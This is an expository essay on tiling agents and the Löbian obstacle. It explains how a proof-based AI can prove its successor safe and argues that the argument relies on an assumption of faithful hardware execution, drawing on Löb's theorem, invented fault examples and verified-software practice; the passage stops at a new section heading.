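# What proofs about an AI's successor assume about its hardware

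## Background: how an agent can prove something about its successor

A tiling agent is an AI agent that can build other agents and whose standard for acting approves building agents with the same standard. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff posed the problem of designing such agents in October 2013, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, for agents that reason by formal proof. Such an agent takes an action only after proving that the action serves its goal, and this includes building another agent. It can prove claims about the successor's code, but whether a physical machine will run that code as written is a separate question.

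### The setting

The parent agent is A1 and the successor it may build is A0, with later agents given lower numbers. A1 has a goal G. The model also has a default outcome, ∅, which is the harmless result that should follow if the successor takes no action. An agent's criterion of action is the rule stating what it must establish before it acts. In the simplest version, the agent must have a proof, in some formal theory T, that the action leads to either ∅ or G. Safe(b) is the statement that action b leads to one of these outcomes. A1 may build A0 only if it can prove Safe(b) where b is the action of building A0.

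Self-modification needs no separate rule here, because the proof treats an agent that rewrites its code as one that builds a second agent with the new code and then switches off. Separate rules could also be evaded. If an agent faced strict limits on changing its own code and loose limits on changing the outside world, it could build an external device to make the forbidden change. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes the result as a sequence of agents π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, each of which proves that creating the next one implies the goal. Hibbard also points out that these agents do not maximise utility, since they take an action because it provably meets a condition, even if a better action exists.

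The interest in tiling comes from safety. Suppose designers give an agent a property they care about, such as a goal that takes human interests into account. If the agent can rewrite itself, that property is worth little unless it survives the rewrite and every later one. In the project description *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), the researcher Abram Demski says that a set of properties tiles if, when predecessor and successor both have them, no self-modification will change them. Researchers first studied tiling in proof-based agents. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport note that Löb's theorem created serious obstacles for this work, and they turn to agents that reason with probabilities. The proof-based approach still has defenders. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes requiring a system that inspects and modifies itself to attach a proof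 to each modification, and argues that progress in program verification and large language models makes this worth trying again.

### Reasoning about a successor one cannot predict

A parent that could foresee each of its successor's actions would have little reason to build it. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not foresee its moves or Kasparov's replies, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game. The reference page *Vingean reflection* describes how this knowledge gave them an abstract but well-founded belief that Deep Blue was "trying to win" and would reason effectively to that end.

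Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is an agent's abstract reasoning about a successor or its own later self. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions even if they are far more intelligent than it is. In the paper's abstract, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) printed in its *New report* announcement (2015), they argue for working at an abstract level because an agent that could predict its successors' actions in detail would already be as smart as they are. They also acknowledge there that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They use proofs because they know of no better formal model of abstract reasoning.

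In the tiling model, the principle becomes a rule about what A1's proof may contain. A1 proves that, for every action b open to A0, if A0 takes b, then A0 has proved Safe(b). A1 does not work out which action A0 will take. It can prove the general statement by inspecting A0's code, much as a programmer can see that one routine never runs until another has returned "valid".

However, A1 needs a slightly different statement: for every b, if A0 takes b, then Safe(b). To prove it, A1 has to infer "b is safe" from "A0 has proved that b is safe". People routinely make this kind of inference, but a theorem limits when a formal theory can make it.

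### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Let T be Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, or a theory that includes it. Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ". Kurt Gödel showed how to code statements and proofs as numbers, so that a theory about numbers can express facts about its own proofs. Write □φ for the arithmetical statement that a T-proof of φ exists. Let ⊥ be a contradiction such as 0 = 1. T is consistent if it does not prove ⊥. The soundness schema for T contains, for each statement φ, the statement □φ → φ, which means that if T proves φ, then φ is true.

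Gödel's second incompleteness theorem concerns consistency. A consistent theory of this strength cannot prove that it is consistent:

If T ⊬ ⊥, then T ⊬ ¬□⊥.

Löb's theorem grew out of a question about self-reference. Gödel had used a sentence that asserts its own unprovability, and in 1952 Leon Henkin asked about sentences that assert their own provability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts the answer that Martin Löb gave three years later. Everything that Peano Arithmetic proves is true of the natural numbers, yet Peano Arithmetic can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only in the trivial case where it already proves φ:

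If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

Löb also showed that T proves the theorem about itself, written as □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question, because a sentence equivalent to its own provability satisfies the theorem's condition and is therefore provable.

Löb's theorem seems wrong to most people at first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, explains it with the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Suppose the conjecture is false. If T could prove the seemingly harmless claim that the conjecture is true if it is provable, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove the conjecture itself, which is false.

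The proof is short. It needs three facts about □, known as the Löb conditions, which hold for all statements A and B:

- If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A. When T proves something, T can also confirm that the proof exists.
- T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). If an implication and its first half are provable, so is its second half.
- T ⊢ □A → □□A. This is the first condition again, now as a theorem inside T.

It also needs a self-referential sentence. For any φ, Gödel's method yields a sentence L such that T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ). L means "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Suppose T ⊢ □φ → φ.

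1. T ⊢ L → (□L → φ). This is one direction of the equivalence that defines L.
2. T ⊢ □(L → (□L → φ)), by the first condition applied to line 1.
3. T ⊢ □L → □(□L → φ), by the second condition.
4. T ⊢ □L → (□□L → □φ), by the second condition once more, applied to the right-hand side of line 3.
5. T ⊢ □L → □□L, by the third condition.
6. T ⊢ □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. T ⊢ □L → φ, from line 6 and the supposition that T ⊢ □φ → φ. The supposition enters only here.
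8. T ⊢ L, because line 7 is the right-hand side of the equivalence that defines L.
9. T ⊢ □L, by the first condition applied to line 8.
10. T ⊢ φ, from lines 7 and 9.

Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is ⊥. The statement ¬□⊥ ("T is consistent") is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, so if T proved this, it would also prove ⊥.

The same result holds outside arithmetic, for any notion of proof, knowledge or belief that obeys the three conditions in a language that allows sentences like L. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) applies this to the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy. It finds that these logics become inconsistent once an agent can form reflective sentences about itself. The problem is worse for logics of knowledge than for arithmetic, because they normally include the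 axiom that what the agent knows is true.

### The Löbian obstacle

A1 has proved that A0 will take an action b only if □Safe(b). If A0 gave A1 a proof of Safe(b) for one particular b, A1 could check it line by line and would then have a proof of its own. But A1 must decide before A0 exists, and its decision must cover every proof that A0 might ever find. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, identifies this difference as what makes self-modification hard. The first agent has to affirm that any judgement the second might make is correct, but it cannot affirm even the soundness of its own reasoning before the modification. Weaver notes that the problem becomes manageable if the second agent may only prove theorems and never act, though such an agent could not do most of what one would want a successor to do.

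In symbols, A1 needs to prove □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every action b. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for those b for which it also proves Safe(b). A1 would therefore have to prove in advance that each of A0's possible actions is safe, which is the work it was building A0 to do. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle.

The following example is invented, and its derivation does not come from the literature. Let s be a statement of arithmetic, and suppose that a certain valve is safe to open exactly if s is true. A0's code allows it to open the valve only if it has found a T-proof of s. A1 has found a counterexample to s, so T ⊢ ¬s, and A1 knows that the valve is dangerous. A1 still cannot prove that A0, its successor, will leave the valve shut, even though A0's safety rule is a good one. A1 can derive from the rule only that if A0 opens the valve, then T proves s and is therefore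 inconsistent, since it also proves ¬s. To rule that out, A1 would have to prove that T is consistent, which it cannot do because it reasons in T itself.

Limiting the length of the proofs that A0 may use does not by itself remove the difficulty, because the main result of Critch's paper is a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. The essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues instead that an agent's belief in the soundness of its logic lies outside the logic and extends to proofs from any source. This may well describe how mathematicians think, but an agent that can act only on proofs in T cannot use a belief that it is unable to prove in T.

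The natural remedy is to give the parent a stronger theory than the successor's. Let T+1 be T together with the soundness schema for T, including its instances for statements with a variable. Let T+2 be T+1 together with the soundness schema for T+1, and so on. An agent that reasons in T+1 can trust another agent's T-proofs despite Löb's theorem, because T+1 has the required statements as axioms. So a parent that uses T+n can approve a successor that uses T+(n−1).

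That successor can approve one that uses T+(n−2), so the level drops by one with each successor. A parent with T+3 builds an agent with T+2, which builds one with T+1, which builds one with T, and this last agent cannot approve any successor that reasons in T. However large n is, the chain ends after n successors. Starting at an infinite level does not prevent this. A parent at level T+ω, which has the soundness schemas of all the finite levels, can trust an agent at any finite level, but it has to pick one, and the chain from there is finite. This happens because every descending sequence of ordinals (the numbers with which mathematicians count beyond the finite) is finite.

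Each generation of agents can also prove less mathematics than the one before, even though the line was meant to improve. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster that grows new ones after each cut, and the player always wins eventually. Peano Arithmetic proves this for hydras of any given height, but it does not prove the single statement that covers all heights. Peano Arithmetic with its soundness schema does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to prevent this decline, but they have drawbacks in what the agents must believe.

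### Program, description and machine

So far the word "agent" has covered three different things. The first is a program, which is a finite string of instructions. The second is a mathematical description of the program's behaviour, which states what follows from those instructions, for example that on every input the program outputs an action b only after its checker has accepted a T-proof of Safe(b). The third is the physical object that runs the program, a chip with a temperature and a supply voltage, whose electrical states engineers interpret as steps of a computation. One can derive the description from the program, and the derivation is correct whether or not anyone builds the chip.

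For a parent that is about to build A0, the distinction comes down to two sentences. Let p be A0's program.

- Program p outputs b only if □Safe(b).
- The machine does b only if □Safe(b).

The first is a theorem about p. A1 needs the second, because G and ∅ are outcomes in the world and a string of instructions brings about neither. To get from the first to the second, A1 must add that the machine does b only if p outputs b. This is an instance of faithful execution, H for short: the premise that the physical machine does what its program specifies. A hardware fault, such as a flipped bit or a processor core that miscalculates, makes H false of a particular machine at a particular moment and leaves the theorem about p untouched. H is also independent of the Löbian obstacle. A parent with an unlimited licence to infer φ from □φ would still need H, and a parent with flawless hardware would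 still face Löb's theorem. (This way of dividing the inference is an analysis of the 2013 setting and does not come from the paper itself.)

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe that traditional models of rational action cleanly separate the agent from its environment, so the agent never has to reason about itself or its internal parts. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about. By extension, the hardware of any successor it builds is also part of that world.

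*Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) discusses a framework by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring for choosing an agent's first policy. The candidates are the policies short enough to run on the machine that first implements the agent. The best policy is the one that, installed at the first step, maximises the expected value of Σ γₜu(π₁:ₜ), where π₁:ₜ is the sequence of policies up to step t, u assigns a value to that sequence, and γₜ is a discount factor. The designers choose only π₁. Later policies depend on transition probabilities ρ, and under this definition the policy at step two need not be the one that π₁ would have picked. Fallenstein and Soares contrast this with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, which assumes that its future versions will choose the actions that maximise expected utility.

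Hibbard comes closest to naming H. An agent that reasons about its environment assumes that its memory is reliable, even if it only computes correlations between its actions and its observations. Hibbard regards the prior probability that the agent assigns to this assumption as arbitrary, and concludes that its proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations would be. This conclusion does not apply to proofs in pure mathematics, since they do not depend on observations. On this view, the theorem about p can be more reliable than the claim about the machine, even when both appear as lines in the same formal proof.

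When a successor will run on a machine that can err, the value of a proof about p depends on how the parent treats hardware faults. The parent may assume H, include possible faults in its model of the successor, or give up certainty and trust the successor only to a degree. In each case, the successor will face the same decision about the next agent, again on hardware that can fail. A fault probability that one generation can safely ignore may or may not stay small over a thousand generations.

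## Where the successor proof relies on the machine

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out the parent's argument for building a successor in equations 2.1 to 2.10. Most are matters of logic, but a few are claims about a physical object.

### The argument in six steps

Build means that A1 builds A0, Does(b) means that A0 performs action b, and Safe(b) means Does(b) → (∅ ∨ G). In this notation, the ten equations reduce to six steps.

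1. A0's design allows it to perform b only if it has a T-proof of Safe(b). This is A0's criterion of action.
2. A1 inspects the design and proves that Build implies, for every b, Does(b) → □Safe(b). This is the inspection premise.
3. For every b, □Safe(b) → Safe(b). This is the soundness step, which turns "proved" into "true".
4. From steps 2 and 3, Build implies, for every b, Does(b) → (∅ ∨ G).
5. Build implies that if A0 performs no action at all, the outcome is ∅. This is the default.
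6. A0 either performs some action or performs none. Step 4 covers one case and step 5 covers the other, so Build → (∅ ∨ G).

Step 6 means that building A0 is a safe action, so A1's criterion permits it. In the paper, the inspection premise is equation 2.3, the soundness step is 2.4, and the default is 2.9.

The default makes A1's task much easier because A1 doesn't have to prove that A0 will find an action that achieves G, which would come close to predicting what A0 will do. Even an A0 that searches forever without finding a proof satisfies every step of the argument. The argument therefore guarantees that A0 does no harm, but not that it achieves anything.

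Löb's theorem blocks step 3 when A1 and A0 both reason in T. Even if this problem were solved, steps 2 and 5 would remain. Neither is a theorem of arithmetic, because Does(b) is a statement about a physical event, such as a motor turning or a valve opening.

### What A1 can learn by inspection

A1 establishes step 2 "by inspection", for instance by confirming that the motors start only after the proof checker has received a valid proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider an agent with an untrusted component Σ that suggests proofs and a trusted component Δ that verifies them. In ordinary logic, a new premise never cancels an old conclusion, so Σ cannot mislead Δ by withholding information; at worst, Δ approves nothing and A0 does not act.

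This division also helps with hardware, though the paper introduces it for a different reason. If a fault makes Σ suggest nonsense, Δ rejects it. In A1, then, only Δ, its stored axioms and the wiring to the motors have to work correctly, and these may be a small part of the machine. Agents that reason with probabilities don't get this benefit. Suppose A0 accepts any bet worth at least $20 on average, and a bet on a fair coin pays $50 for heads and $10 for tails. The bet is worth $30 on average, so Δ approves it. But if Σ has already seen the coin land tails and doesn't pass this on to Δ, Δ has approved a bet worth $10.

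*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no inspection program can correctly judge every change an AI system might propose to itself. The paper defines a gate as a program that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed successor. It measures improvement with a score, which in the simplest case is 1 if the successor outputs 1 on a fixed input and 0 otherwise. For any gate, the paper constructs a successor that runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. Every gate therefore wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects some change. Letting the gate flip coins doesn't help. If such a gate erred with probability at most one third on every change, a deterministic gate could simulate all its possible coin flips and decide every case correctly, which the proof has already ruled out.

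Despite this result, A1 can meet the successor proof's requirement that it never approve a bad design, by rejecting every design it cannot verify. It will miss some good successors, but it can still approve designs written to be easy to inspect. Moser and colleagues also recover both guarantees by limiting the length of each evaluation and the number of proposals, then simulating every candidate. But a parent that simulates its successor has predicted its behavior, which Vingean reflection was meant to avoid. The recovered guarantees also cover only the score on the limited evaluation. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which this score rises at every step while the true score falls.

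This model treats an agent purely as a program, so even with a perfect gate A1 would still have to add premises about hardware.

### The physical premises

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's phrase for suitable hardware is "crisply behaving transistors". The voltages in a digital circuit vary continuously, but engineers treat those above one level as 1 and those below another as 0. As long as every voltage stays clearly on one side or the other, A1 can reason about the chip as if it were reasoning about the program. The six steps rely on at least six claims about physical machines. (This list is an analysis of the argument and does not come from the paper.)

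- A1's act of building produces the machine that A1 inspected. An error in copying the program into memory would produce a different agent. If A1 is rewriting its own code, the old program must also have stopped.
- No signal reaches a motor except through the checker.
- The checker and the stored axioms stay intact for as long as A0 runs. A1 inspects the design once, before A0 exists, but this claim covers every later moment.
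- A machine that performs no action does no harm. A battery can catch fire while the program is idle, and a heavy robot can fall on someone.
- A0's sensors add only true statements to its beliefs.
- A1's own checker worked when it accepted the proof that building A0 is safe.

The claims about copying, wiring and storage support the inspection premise. The claim about idle machines is the default itself. The claim that A1's own checker works does not appear in any of the six steps, and adding it as a seventh would help little, because A1 would use the same checker to verify its proof. Checking everything twice helps against an intermittent fault, but not against a processor core that makes the same mistake each time. Self-modification makes this worse, because A0 then inherits A1's hardware. A core that gets one kind of comparison wrong could lead A1 to approve a defective design and later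 lead A0 to accept an invalid proof.

The claim about sensors is harder to prove, because A0 will learn things from its sensors that A1 did not know when it decided to build A0. A1 could check A0's behaviour separately for every combination of sensor readings, but even twenty on/off sensors have more than a million combinations. The paper avoids this with a central trust lemma (equations 6.7 and 6.9). Roughly, if A0 comes to believe something about its surroundings, then it is true. The lemma assumes that A0 records a sensor as being in a certain state only when the sensor really is in that state.

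To state the lemma, A1 must be able to express what is true in a model of its surroundings. The paper uses ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, for this. The agent that built A1 then needs ZF plus the assumption that ZF has a model, and the agent before that needs still stronger axioms. This added strength supports only the inference from what A0 believes to what is true. It doesn't protect against a loose wire that makes a sensor report an empty room when someone is standing in it. A0 would add the false report to its axioms and could then prove, without any error in its reasoning, that closing a heavy door is safe.

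### Three faults

The earlier valve example shows how hardware faults affect the proof. In it, A0 may open a dangerous valve only if it has a T-proof of the statement s. T refutes s, so as long as T is consistent, a faithful A0 leaves the valve shut. The three faults below are invented, and their analysis does not come from the literature.

Suppose first that a bit flips in a stored axiom. Peano Arithmetic has the axiom x + 0 = x. In the common ASCII code for text, the characters "0" and "1" differ in a single bit, so one flip can turn the stored axiom into x + 1 = x. The damaged axioms contradict each other within a few lines:

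- The damaged axiom, with 0 for x, gives 0 + 1 = 0.
- The axiom that defines addition step by step gives 0 + 1 = (0 + 0) + 1, where the final "+ 1" means "the next number after".
- So 0 is the next number after 0 + 0. But another axiom states that 0 does not come after any number.

Every statement follows from a contradiction, including s. A0 finds a proof of s, its checker correctly confirms that each line follows from the stored axioms, and A0 opens the valve. If b is the action of opening the valve, Does(b) is now true but □Safe(b) is false, because T itself has no such proof, so the inspection premise has failed. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes trust between logical agents as depending on the assumption that they all share the same axioms, and after the flip A0 no longer shares A1's.

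In the second case the axioms are intact and the checker makes a mistake. To apply the rule that A and A → B together give B, the checker must confirm that A is the same formula in both places. T proves 0 = 0, and it also proves 0 = 1 → s, since anything follows from a falsehood. If the checker treats "0 = 0" and "0 = 1" as the same formula, which again takes only one wrong bit, it will accept s. The inspection premise fails as before, since A0 acts although no T-proof of s exists.

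The corrupted axiom and the faulty comparison call for different precautions. If A0 checks its proof again against the corrupted axiom, it gets the same answer, but a second check will usually catch a comparison that went wrong once. A0 may also try a great many candidate proofs, and each invalid one is another chance for the checker to accept a proof wrongly. Rejecting a valid proof is harmless in this setting, because A0 then does nothing, and the default covers that.

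In the third case, the line to the valve's motor is stuck on. The valve opens even though the axioms are intact and the checker has accepted nothing. A0 has therefore moved the valve without a proof, so the inspection premise fails. The default fails too, because A1 accepted inaction as harmless on the assumption that A0's motors stay still when it selects no action. A1 could make the default true by counting every motor movement as an action, even one that the program never selected, but the inspection premise would still be false. Counting only what the program selects would make the inspection premise true but leave the default false.

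The soundness step still holds under all three faults. For opening the valve, the step is "if T proves that opening the valve is safe, then opening the valve is safe". T does not prove that opening the valve is safe, so the conditional is true no matter how much damage the open valve does.

The first case can also be described as one where A0 does have a proof, but from corrupted axioms, so its reasoning is unsound. Here □ means "provable from whatever axioms A0 has in memory", which makes the inspection premise true and the soundness step false. But Löb's theorem plays no part in this failure. The theorem concerns a soundness schema that is true but that T cannot prove, whereas this schema is false, and any stronger theory that proved it would itself be wrong.

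Another problem arises if T includes axioms about A0's own motors, such as "the valve moves only on command". If a line sticks, that axiom is false, and T may then prove false things about the world. Someone would have to correct the axiom, because adding more axioms would leave the error in place. It is clearer to keep such claims outside T, as separate premises.

If A1 reasons in the stronger theory T+1, it can prove step 3. But in each of the three cases it still concludes, by correct reasoning, that building A0 leads to ∅ or G, and the valve still opens. If the hardware never failed, the inspection premise and the default would be true, but an A1 that reasons in T still could not prove step 3.

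### Two repairs of the soundness step

If each parent has a stronger theory than its successor, the chain of successors eventually ends. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for a way to keep it going, and some natural ideas fail badly. One is to let A0 perform b if ψ(b) holds, where ψ(b) means "b is safe, or T proves ψ(b)", in the hope that the chain of proofs must eventually reach a proof of safety. The definition immediately gives □ψ(b) → ψ(b), so by Löb's theorem T proves ψ(b) for every b, however dangerous.

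Their first successful construction uses an endless sequence of theories, T–0, T–1, T–2 and so on. Each contains all of T, plus axioms that let an agent infer φ from a proof of φ in the next theory. A1 reasons in T–0, its successor in T–1, and the successor's successor in T–2, so no agent ever has less than T.

In this simple form the theories are inconsistent. They all have the same structure, so raising every index by one turns any proof in T–0 into a proof in T–1, and T–0 can prove this. T–0 therefore proves that if φ is provable in T–0, it is also provable in T–1, and so is true. This is the soundness schema for T–0 itself, so by Löb's theorem T–0 proves everything.

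To prevent this, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff add a condition to the axioms. Let C(n) be the statement that the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF. In T–n, an agent may infer φ from a T–(n+1) proof of φ only if C(n) holds. If ZF is consistent, T can confirm C(n) for any particular n by checking the number, so every agent in the sequence can trust the next one. But if T is Peano Arithmetic, it cannot prove that C(n) holds for all n, because that would prove ZF consistent. T–0 can therefore no longer show that its proofs remain valid when every index is raised.

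The repaired theories are consistent. If T–0 proved a contradiction, the proof would have a first false line. T's axioms are true, so that line must be a trust axiom of the form "if C(0), then if T–1 proves φ, φ is true", where C(0) is true, T–1 proves φ, and φ is false. The T–1 proof of φ also has a first false line, which leads to a T–2 proof of something false, and so on without end. C(n) would then hold for every n, which means that ZF is consistent. This argument can be formalized in a theory slightly stronger than T. If T–0 proved a contradiction, that theory could verify the proof and conclude that ZF is consistent, which it is too weak to do.

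T–0 proves that a contradiction would follow if C(n) held for every n, so it also proves that some n encodes a contradiction in ZF, the standard set theory. An agent that reasons in T–0 therefore holds the strange belief that ZF is inconsistent, even though T–0 can prove, for any specific number, that the number does not encode a contradiction.

The other construction, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent use the same theory, Tκ. It adds to T a symbol κ for a natural number that the theory does not specify. The new axioms state that if κ is greater than 0 and Tκ proves φ, then φ is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. These axioms are consistent, and κ can have any value, by induction. If κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially. If the axioms of Tκ are all true when κ is n, then everything Tκ proves is also true when κ is n, which is all that the new axioms require when κ is n + 1.

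If A0 has proved that an action is safe for κ steps, and κ is positive, A1 can conclude that the action is safe for at least κ − 1 steps. This allows A1 to build an A0 that reasons in the same theory. Viewed from outside the theory, κ may be arbitrarily large, so the trust need not run out at any particular step. However, it is unclear what κ would mean to an agent that believed Tκ. κ does not measure how long a machine will last, so if a component fails at the third step, the machine misbehaves whatever the value of κ.

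Both constructions keep the form of the inspection premise. With the sequence of theories, A1 must know that A0 acts only on a T–1 proof of safety, and with Tκ, that A0 acts only on a proof that the action is safe for κ steps. A corrupted axiom, a faulty checker or a stuck motor line can make either claim false. Tκ and the T–n theories replace step 3 in different ways, but steps 2 and 5 still need the same hardware.

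Later approaches to the obstacle have also concentrated on the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* presents two logics that avoid the obstacle while keeping what it describes as a defensible model of human-like knowledge and belief. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, gets a basic form of tiling by having the parent prove that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly. The parent can still rely on those proofs only if the successor's checker rejects anything that is not a proof. A contributor to the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators* has lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and need solutions that look much less suspicious. That objection concerns the odd beliefs that the logical repairs require, so it would apply equally to agents on perfect hardware.

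### Weaver's account of delegation

Weaver, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, replaces truth with a weaker notion, assertibility. A statement φ is assertible, written ■φ, if it has a perfect rational justification. Weaver's axioms allow the inference from φ to ■φ but not, in general, from ■φ to φ, and they do not assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. With these weaker assumptions, the system can prove □φ → ■φ, which says that if the system proves φ, then φ is assertible. If the arithmetic it starts from is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical statement or proves that one is assertible.

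In Weaver's treatment of delegation, an agent M1 considers activating a second agent M2. Let Γ be the statement that they achieve their goal. M2 may act only if it can prove that its action makes Γ assertible to depth κ₂, written as Γ with κ₂ copies of the symbol ■ in front. M1 has the same criterion with depth κ₁ = κ₂ + 1. The system does not specify either value.

1. M2 performs an action only if the system proves that this action makes Γ assertible to depth κ₂.
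2. If M1 activates M2, then M2 will perform some action.
3. So if M1 activates M2, M2 performs some action n, and the system proves "if M2 performs n, then Γ is assertible to depth κ₂".
4. Whatever the system proves is assertible, so the conditional in step 3 is assertible. It is also assertible that M2 performs n, because it does perform n.
5. So it is assertible that Γ is assertible to depth κ₂. This makes Γ assertible to depth κ₁, as M1's criterion requires.

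M2 can justify activating a third agent in the same way, and so on. Weaver calls Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions clever but nonstandard in flavour, and thinks this is probably unavoidable unless someone poses the problem differently. His own solution is also nonstandard. Intuitively, he says, κ₁ is some very large number that nobody has specified.

Step 4 serves the same purpose as the soundness step. Steps 1 and 2 are assumptions about M2, and Weaver assumes that M1 can prove them. Step 1 is the inspection premise again, and the same three faults defeat it. Step 2 has no counterpart in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's argument, where a successor that does nothing falls under the default. Weaver suggests that step 2 could be trivial if a brute-force method of reaching the goal exists and M2 only has to look for a faster one. One could also define the goal so that an exhaustive but unsuccessful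 search counts as success. In either case, M2 has to switch on and run. If the checker rejects every proof or the power supply fails, Weaver's guarantee fails, while Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's still holds as long as an idle machine is harmless.

A simpler case in the same paper shows that a repair to the logic can make an agent more exposed to faults. An agent M builds an assistant to prove theorems for it, using the same axioms, and the assistant reports that it has proved a statement that would allow M to act. In an ordinary theory, M cannot rely on this report and has to fetch the proof and check every line. Weaver regards this as a paradox, because M already knows how the check will turn out. He removes it with a rule that a proof of ■φ permits any action that a proof of φ would permit, so M can act on the report alone.

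Weaver does not discuss hardware faults. If the assistant's hardware can fail, the result of checking its proof line by line is uncertain, and that check is how M would detect the assistant's mistake. M previously had to do this check because of Löb's theorem, which is unrelated to hardware, and the new rule lets M skip it. M could keep the check as a precaution when the proof is short enough. But Weaver also wants the rule for proofs too long for any machine to go through, and M cannot check those.

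## Whether faithful execution may be assumed

In section 7 of their paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff deal with unreliable machines by treating the processor separately from everything else. A program's steps inside the processor are so nearly deterministic that the agent may treat them as certain. Everything outside the processor is uncertain, so the agent reasons about it with probabilities. They make this distinction expressly to avoid reasoning about programs that execute only with some probability.

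Demski and colleagues make much the same assumption in *Understanding Trust*, although their agents reason with probabilities throughout. They say the details of the hardware don't matter as long as it provides adequate guarantees of running the software faithfully. Their formal model is stricter and makes every self-modification certain to work, though they are not convinced that this is the best approach. They also don't define "adequate". It could cover a chip that errs once in ten years, but an agent that acts only on proofs would be assuming something false if it treated that chip as one that never errs.

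### Reasons to assume it

The best reason for assuming H is that it lets researchers work on one problem at a time. A design that fails on a perfect machine will not work on a faulty one, so it makes sense to find designs that work on perfect machines first and consider faults afterwards. Allowing for faults from the start would also make it harder to tell whether a proof had failed because of Löb's theorem or because the hardware might fail.

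H is also a claim about the machine, whatever program it runs, so anyone who has used the same model of processor can supply evidence for H. A parent about to build A0 has no experience of A0, but it may have records from thousands of similar chips that have run other programs for years. Those records would be much harder to use if the parent judged the program and machine together as a single new object.

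Hardware may not be the most likely cause of failure. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, lists the ways a program could misbehave even after being proved correct. The machine may fail, the manual may describe the machine wrongly, the compiler or the proof checker may contain a mistake, or the specification may not describe what the customer wanted. McCarthy grants that machines sometimes fail, but thinks we would be a lot better off if machine error were the usual reason programs don't meet their specifications.

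### What verified software takes for granted

People who prove real software correct routinely assume H. The developers of seL4, a kernel (the small core of an operating system that protects programs from one another), have a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the hardware must work as the formal model predicts, be free of tampering, and run within its operating conditions. The developers also assume without proof that about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of startup code are correct. If a cosmic ray changes the memory at random, the proof's predictions no longer apply.

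The correctness proof of the seL4 kernel relies on fewer assumptions than it once did. *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel* assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were all correct. On some processor architectures, an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output, so nobody has to trust the compiler there. The kernel's developers have also proved an earlier version of the boot code correct. But they expect that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that people will have to validate them by means other than proof.

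CakeML, a project built around a verified compiler, extends the proof towards the hardware. Loow, Abrahamsson and Fox (2019) connected the compiler to Silver, a small processor they had also verified, so that a single theorem could cover both. A physical copy of Silver could still differ from the description that the theorem is about. Lecture slides from KTH, a Swedish technical university, give the typical assumptions behind compilers of this kind, including that the outside world does not modify the memory allocated to the program. A particle that flips a bit in that memory violates this assumption. The slides also describe an exception, similar to the default outcome ∅, in which a compiled program follows the source code up to some point and then stops because it has run out of memory.

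*Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes how Intel used proof to verify the design of the part of the Core i7 that carries out calculations. This part implements more than 2,700 distinct low-level instructions, and verifying it took about twenty person-years. The engineers reasoned about a register-transfer description, which is source code that specifies how data move through the circuit. A proof about this description applies to every chip of that design, but it cannot detect a manufacturing defect in a particular chip.

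Three bugs escaped the verification and reached the silicon. One got through because the specification wrongly treated a condition as irrelevant. Another was in logic that the engineers had not yet verified. The third was in a protocol that the circuit followed correctly but that gave the wrong result. None of the bugs involved an error in a proof, and every other major component of the chip had more escaped bugs. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) describes this approach to verification as standard practice in virtually all Intel Core projects over the previous two decades.

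Intel's engineers automatically turned each assumption behind their proofs into a small monitor that ran alongside simulations of the whole chip, and had to refine many of the assumptions as a result. The parent agent, A1, could likewise fit A0 with monitors for temperature, voltage and memory errors. These could stop A0 when H looked doubtful, and the default covers an A0 that has stopped, but they would not prove H.

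### Fetzer's objection

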